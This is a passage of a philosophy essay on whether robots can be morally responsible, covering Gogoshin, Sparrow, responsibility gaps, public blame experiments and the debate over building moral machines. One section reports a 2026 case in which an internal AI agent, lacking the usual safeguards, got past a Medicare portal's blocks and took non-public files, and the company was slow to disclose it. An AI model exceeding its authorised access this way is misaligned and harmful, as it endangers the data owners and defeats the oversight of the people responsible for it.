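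An anonymous referee suggested another possibility to List. Judges decide whether someone was negligent by comparing his conduct with what would have been reasonable, so they don't need to know what was going on in his mind. By that standard, a robot can act unreasonably without being a moral agent. The agency would then be liable for the robot much as an employer is liable for a careless employee. This is easier to defend than strict liability, because the agency would pay for the gossip but not for harm that even a careful human carer would have caused.

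### Robots that keep the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks some robots could be responsible in their own right without consciousness or much insight into morality. She starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is a fitting target for responses such as resentment, blame and praise. She then looks at what those responses require of people.

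In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him, which hurts, so the man may keep his promise next time. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. It only gives the man another reason to keep his word, and he can act on that reason without caring about promises. Gogoshin concludes that blame trains people's behaviour directly but improves their grasp of moral reasons only indirectly, if at all.

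People don't distinguish well between motives when they praise someone either. They admire a man who helps only to impress onlookers, because they can't see his motive. Gogoshin argues that in practice, people therefore treat someone as responsible if he can reliably behave as moral norms require. She concludes that a robot that could do this would also be responsible and would belong to the moral community in Strawson's sense. She leaves it to engineers to find out whether such a robot is possible. She doesn't think it would be morally autonomous, but she suspects that many adults aren't either, and a stricter standard would exclude them as well.

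Her argument is a useful warning against demanding more of robots than of people, but she underestimates how much people care about motives. Annie will be much angrier with a visitor who breaks her vase by throwing it than with one who breaks it by tripping. Gogoshin could rightly answer that Annie has to guess the visitor's motive from his behaviour, but his motive is still what she is guessing at. Like Coeckelbergh in his appeal to appearances, Gogoshin treats people's evidence as the thing they are trying to judge.

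The account also has odd implications for blame. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. A lifelong swindler would then be less responsible for his lies than an honest man would be for a single lie. Similarly, Annie could hold the robot responsible for betraying her only if it was very good at keeping secrets, because a robot that regularly gave them away wouldn't be a responsible agent.

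### Nobody to punish

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who wrote about autonomous weapons in 2007, argues in a passage List quotes that people can't hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. They could blame the officer who sent the weapon into battle, but he would sometimes have to answer for actions he couldn't control. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer.

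It is hard to see how Annie could punish her robot. She could switch it off, but if it feels nothing and has no life to miss, that would not harm it. A court could fine it, but the comment on List's article points out that unless the law makes machines into persons, a company will probably hold the money and so pay the fine.

However, someone can be responsible without being a suitable target for punishment. A murderer who dies before the police find him was responsible for the murder, although nobody can punish him. Gogoshin similarly distinguishes between whether someone is blameworthy and whether it is appropriate for anyone to actively blame them. So Sparrow gives a good reason to think that holding a robot responsible would often be pointless, but a weaker reason to think that the robot couldn't be responsible. Someone could reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that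 punishment can hurt. How much this matters depends on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer or mainly owe their victims an explanation, an apology and repair.

A robot could do some of what we expect of a wrongdoer. Gogoshin suggests that engineers could make it learn from people's disapproval, and that robots might take on repair work that is too dangerous for humans. But she accepts that it wouldn't feel guilty and that nobody could really forgive it. Blame would then have no proper target, which she calls a "blame vacuum", and people might blame a convenient human instead.

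She proposes institutions that stand in for wrongdoers who can't make amends, including some humans as well as robots. After the robot's gossip, for instance, such an institution could send somebody to explain to Annie what had happened, help her deal with the neighbours and make sure the robot had changed. This would give Annie much of what she could reasonably want from a culprit, though it wouldn't settle whether the robot was responsible.

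### The agent that got into Medicare

In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given the agent the job of researching medical spending and said the company hadn't intended the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

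When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in September, he described the agent as if it were a stubborn person. The portal's blocks amounted to a refusal, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But it was OpenAI that had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

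Kwon called the breach accidental and devoted much of his apology to what the company did afterwards. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only on 19 September. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

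There is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people decided when to send the email and to whom. The break-in is a harder case. It seems to meet Himmelreich's third condition, since a human researcher who got round a government's security would be responsible for it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's models "took actions we did not intend". If so, the company didn't break in deliberately. But it designed, authorised and operated the agent, and gave it access to the internet without the usual safeguards. If that was careless, OpenAI may be fully responsible for the break-in, and there is no gap. It isn't clear from the public facts how careful the company was.

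The government has also aimed its response at companies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, and it plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

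That offence would cover careless companies, but it wouldn't close a responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense. A company that had taken every reasonable step would commit no offence, and this is the situation in which nobody is fully responsible. At most, such a law can make people take more care, so that these situations become rarer.

OpenAI may face no penalty for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no existing law, but Albanese didn't directly answer reporters who asked whether this was why the company had avoided charges. The government expects to introduce its AI legislation in parliament in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,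 create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies can currently choose whether to disclose such breaches, but OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report them.

### Whom do people blame?

Albanese talked about the agent as if it had a will of its own, while his government pursued the company. Experiments suggest that many people are similarly divided.

In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had 40 students play a scavenger hunt with a humanoid robot called Robovie. A student who found enough objects was supposed to win $20, but Robovie miscounted and refused to admit the mistake. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they considered it less accountable than a human but more than a vending machine.

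The students made a more basic mistake about Robovie. People in another room were secretly controlling it, so it had made no decision for which anyone could hold it accountable. The experiment strongly suggests that a robot's appearance and manner can lead people to blame it, so their blame is poor evidence that a robot is a moral agent.

People also disagree about whether it makes sense to judge a machine morally. In 2019, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz reported surveys about a military strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. 72% of respondents were comfortable judging an AI that made the decision, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. Those who did judge the machines mostly thought the machines should do the same as a human pilot, and more than 80% favoured the strike. There was a bigger difference in how much they blamed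 humans and machines for their decisions. The researchers think this is partly because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify what the pilot does, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

In two studies published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and his colleagues surveyed 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they didn't think these agents had mental states and didn't expect the punishment to deter anyone or achieve retribution. Sparrow would presumably share their doubts about the punishment but not their wish to impose it. The finding is convenient for companies, because people who direct some of their anger at a robot may be less angry at those who built it.

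None of this shows whether the machines are responsible. If Annie's whole building blamed her robot, we would learn a lot about the neighbours and how the robot comes across. To find out whether they were right, we would still have to test whether it responds to moral reasons and settle what else responsibility requires. Even Gogoshin, who bases responsibility on people's practices, doesn't count a robot as responsible merely because somebody is angry with it. She asks which agents can do what those practices demand.

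### Should anyone build them?

If machines with moral skills make it harder to say who is responsible, perhaps engineers shouldn't build them. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that machine ethicists haven't given a good reason to build them, and that nobody should develop such machines commercially until they do.

Machine ethicists often say that robots must be able to reason morally because they will inevitably face moral situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that facing such situations doesn't mean a robot must reason morally. A guide dog, for example, works in situations where a person could die, but its trainers don't teach it ethics, and its owner remains in charge. Machine ethicists also say that moral machines would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that reducing harm requires safe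 machines, and that calling a safety feature "moral" only causes confusion about who is responsible.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan defended building moral robots in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They think robots will need moral skills as they take on richer social roles, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They would rather discuss which moral machines to build, and for which settings, than whether to build any.

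Annie's case gives some support to both sides. The manufacturer could have protected her secret with a safety rule that the robot must never discuss her health with visitors. The rule is easy to check, and if the robot broke it, it would be clear that the manufacturer had failed. But the rule would also stop the robot from telling an ambulance crew what medication she was taking. The manufacturer could add an exception for ambulance crews, and then others for a visiting nurse, for a daughter Annie has told and for a daughter she hasn't. By then it would have built an ethics module like the rehabilitation robot's, even if it didn't call it one.

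Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are probably right about many machines, whose makers can keep them out of situations that call for moral judgement. Semler's view that some decisions need a person who can feel how serious they are is another reason to limit machines in this way. But Formosa and Ryan have the better argument about a robot that lives with someone, because almost everything it learns about that person could be a secret.

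People can give a robot moral skills without having to treat it as a culprit. The manufacturer chose, tested and sold the module, so a bad module adds to the manufacturer's responsibility. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that the manufacturer will advertise the robot as a moral agent and then, when it betrays somebody, say that the robot made its own decision. A regulator could reduce that danger by requiring the manufacturer to accept liability for the module's decisions before selling any robots.
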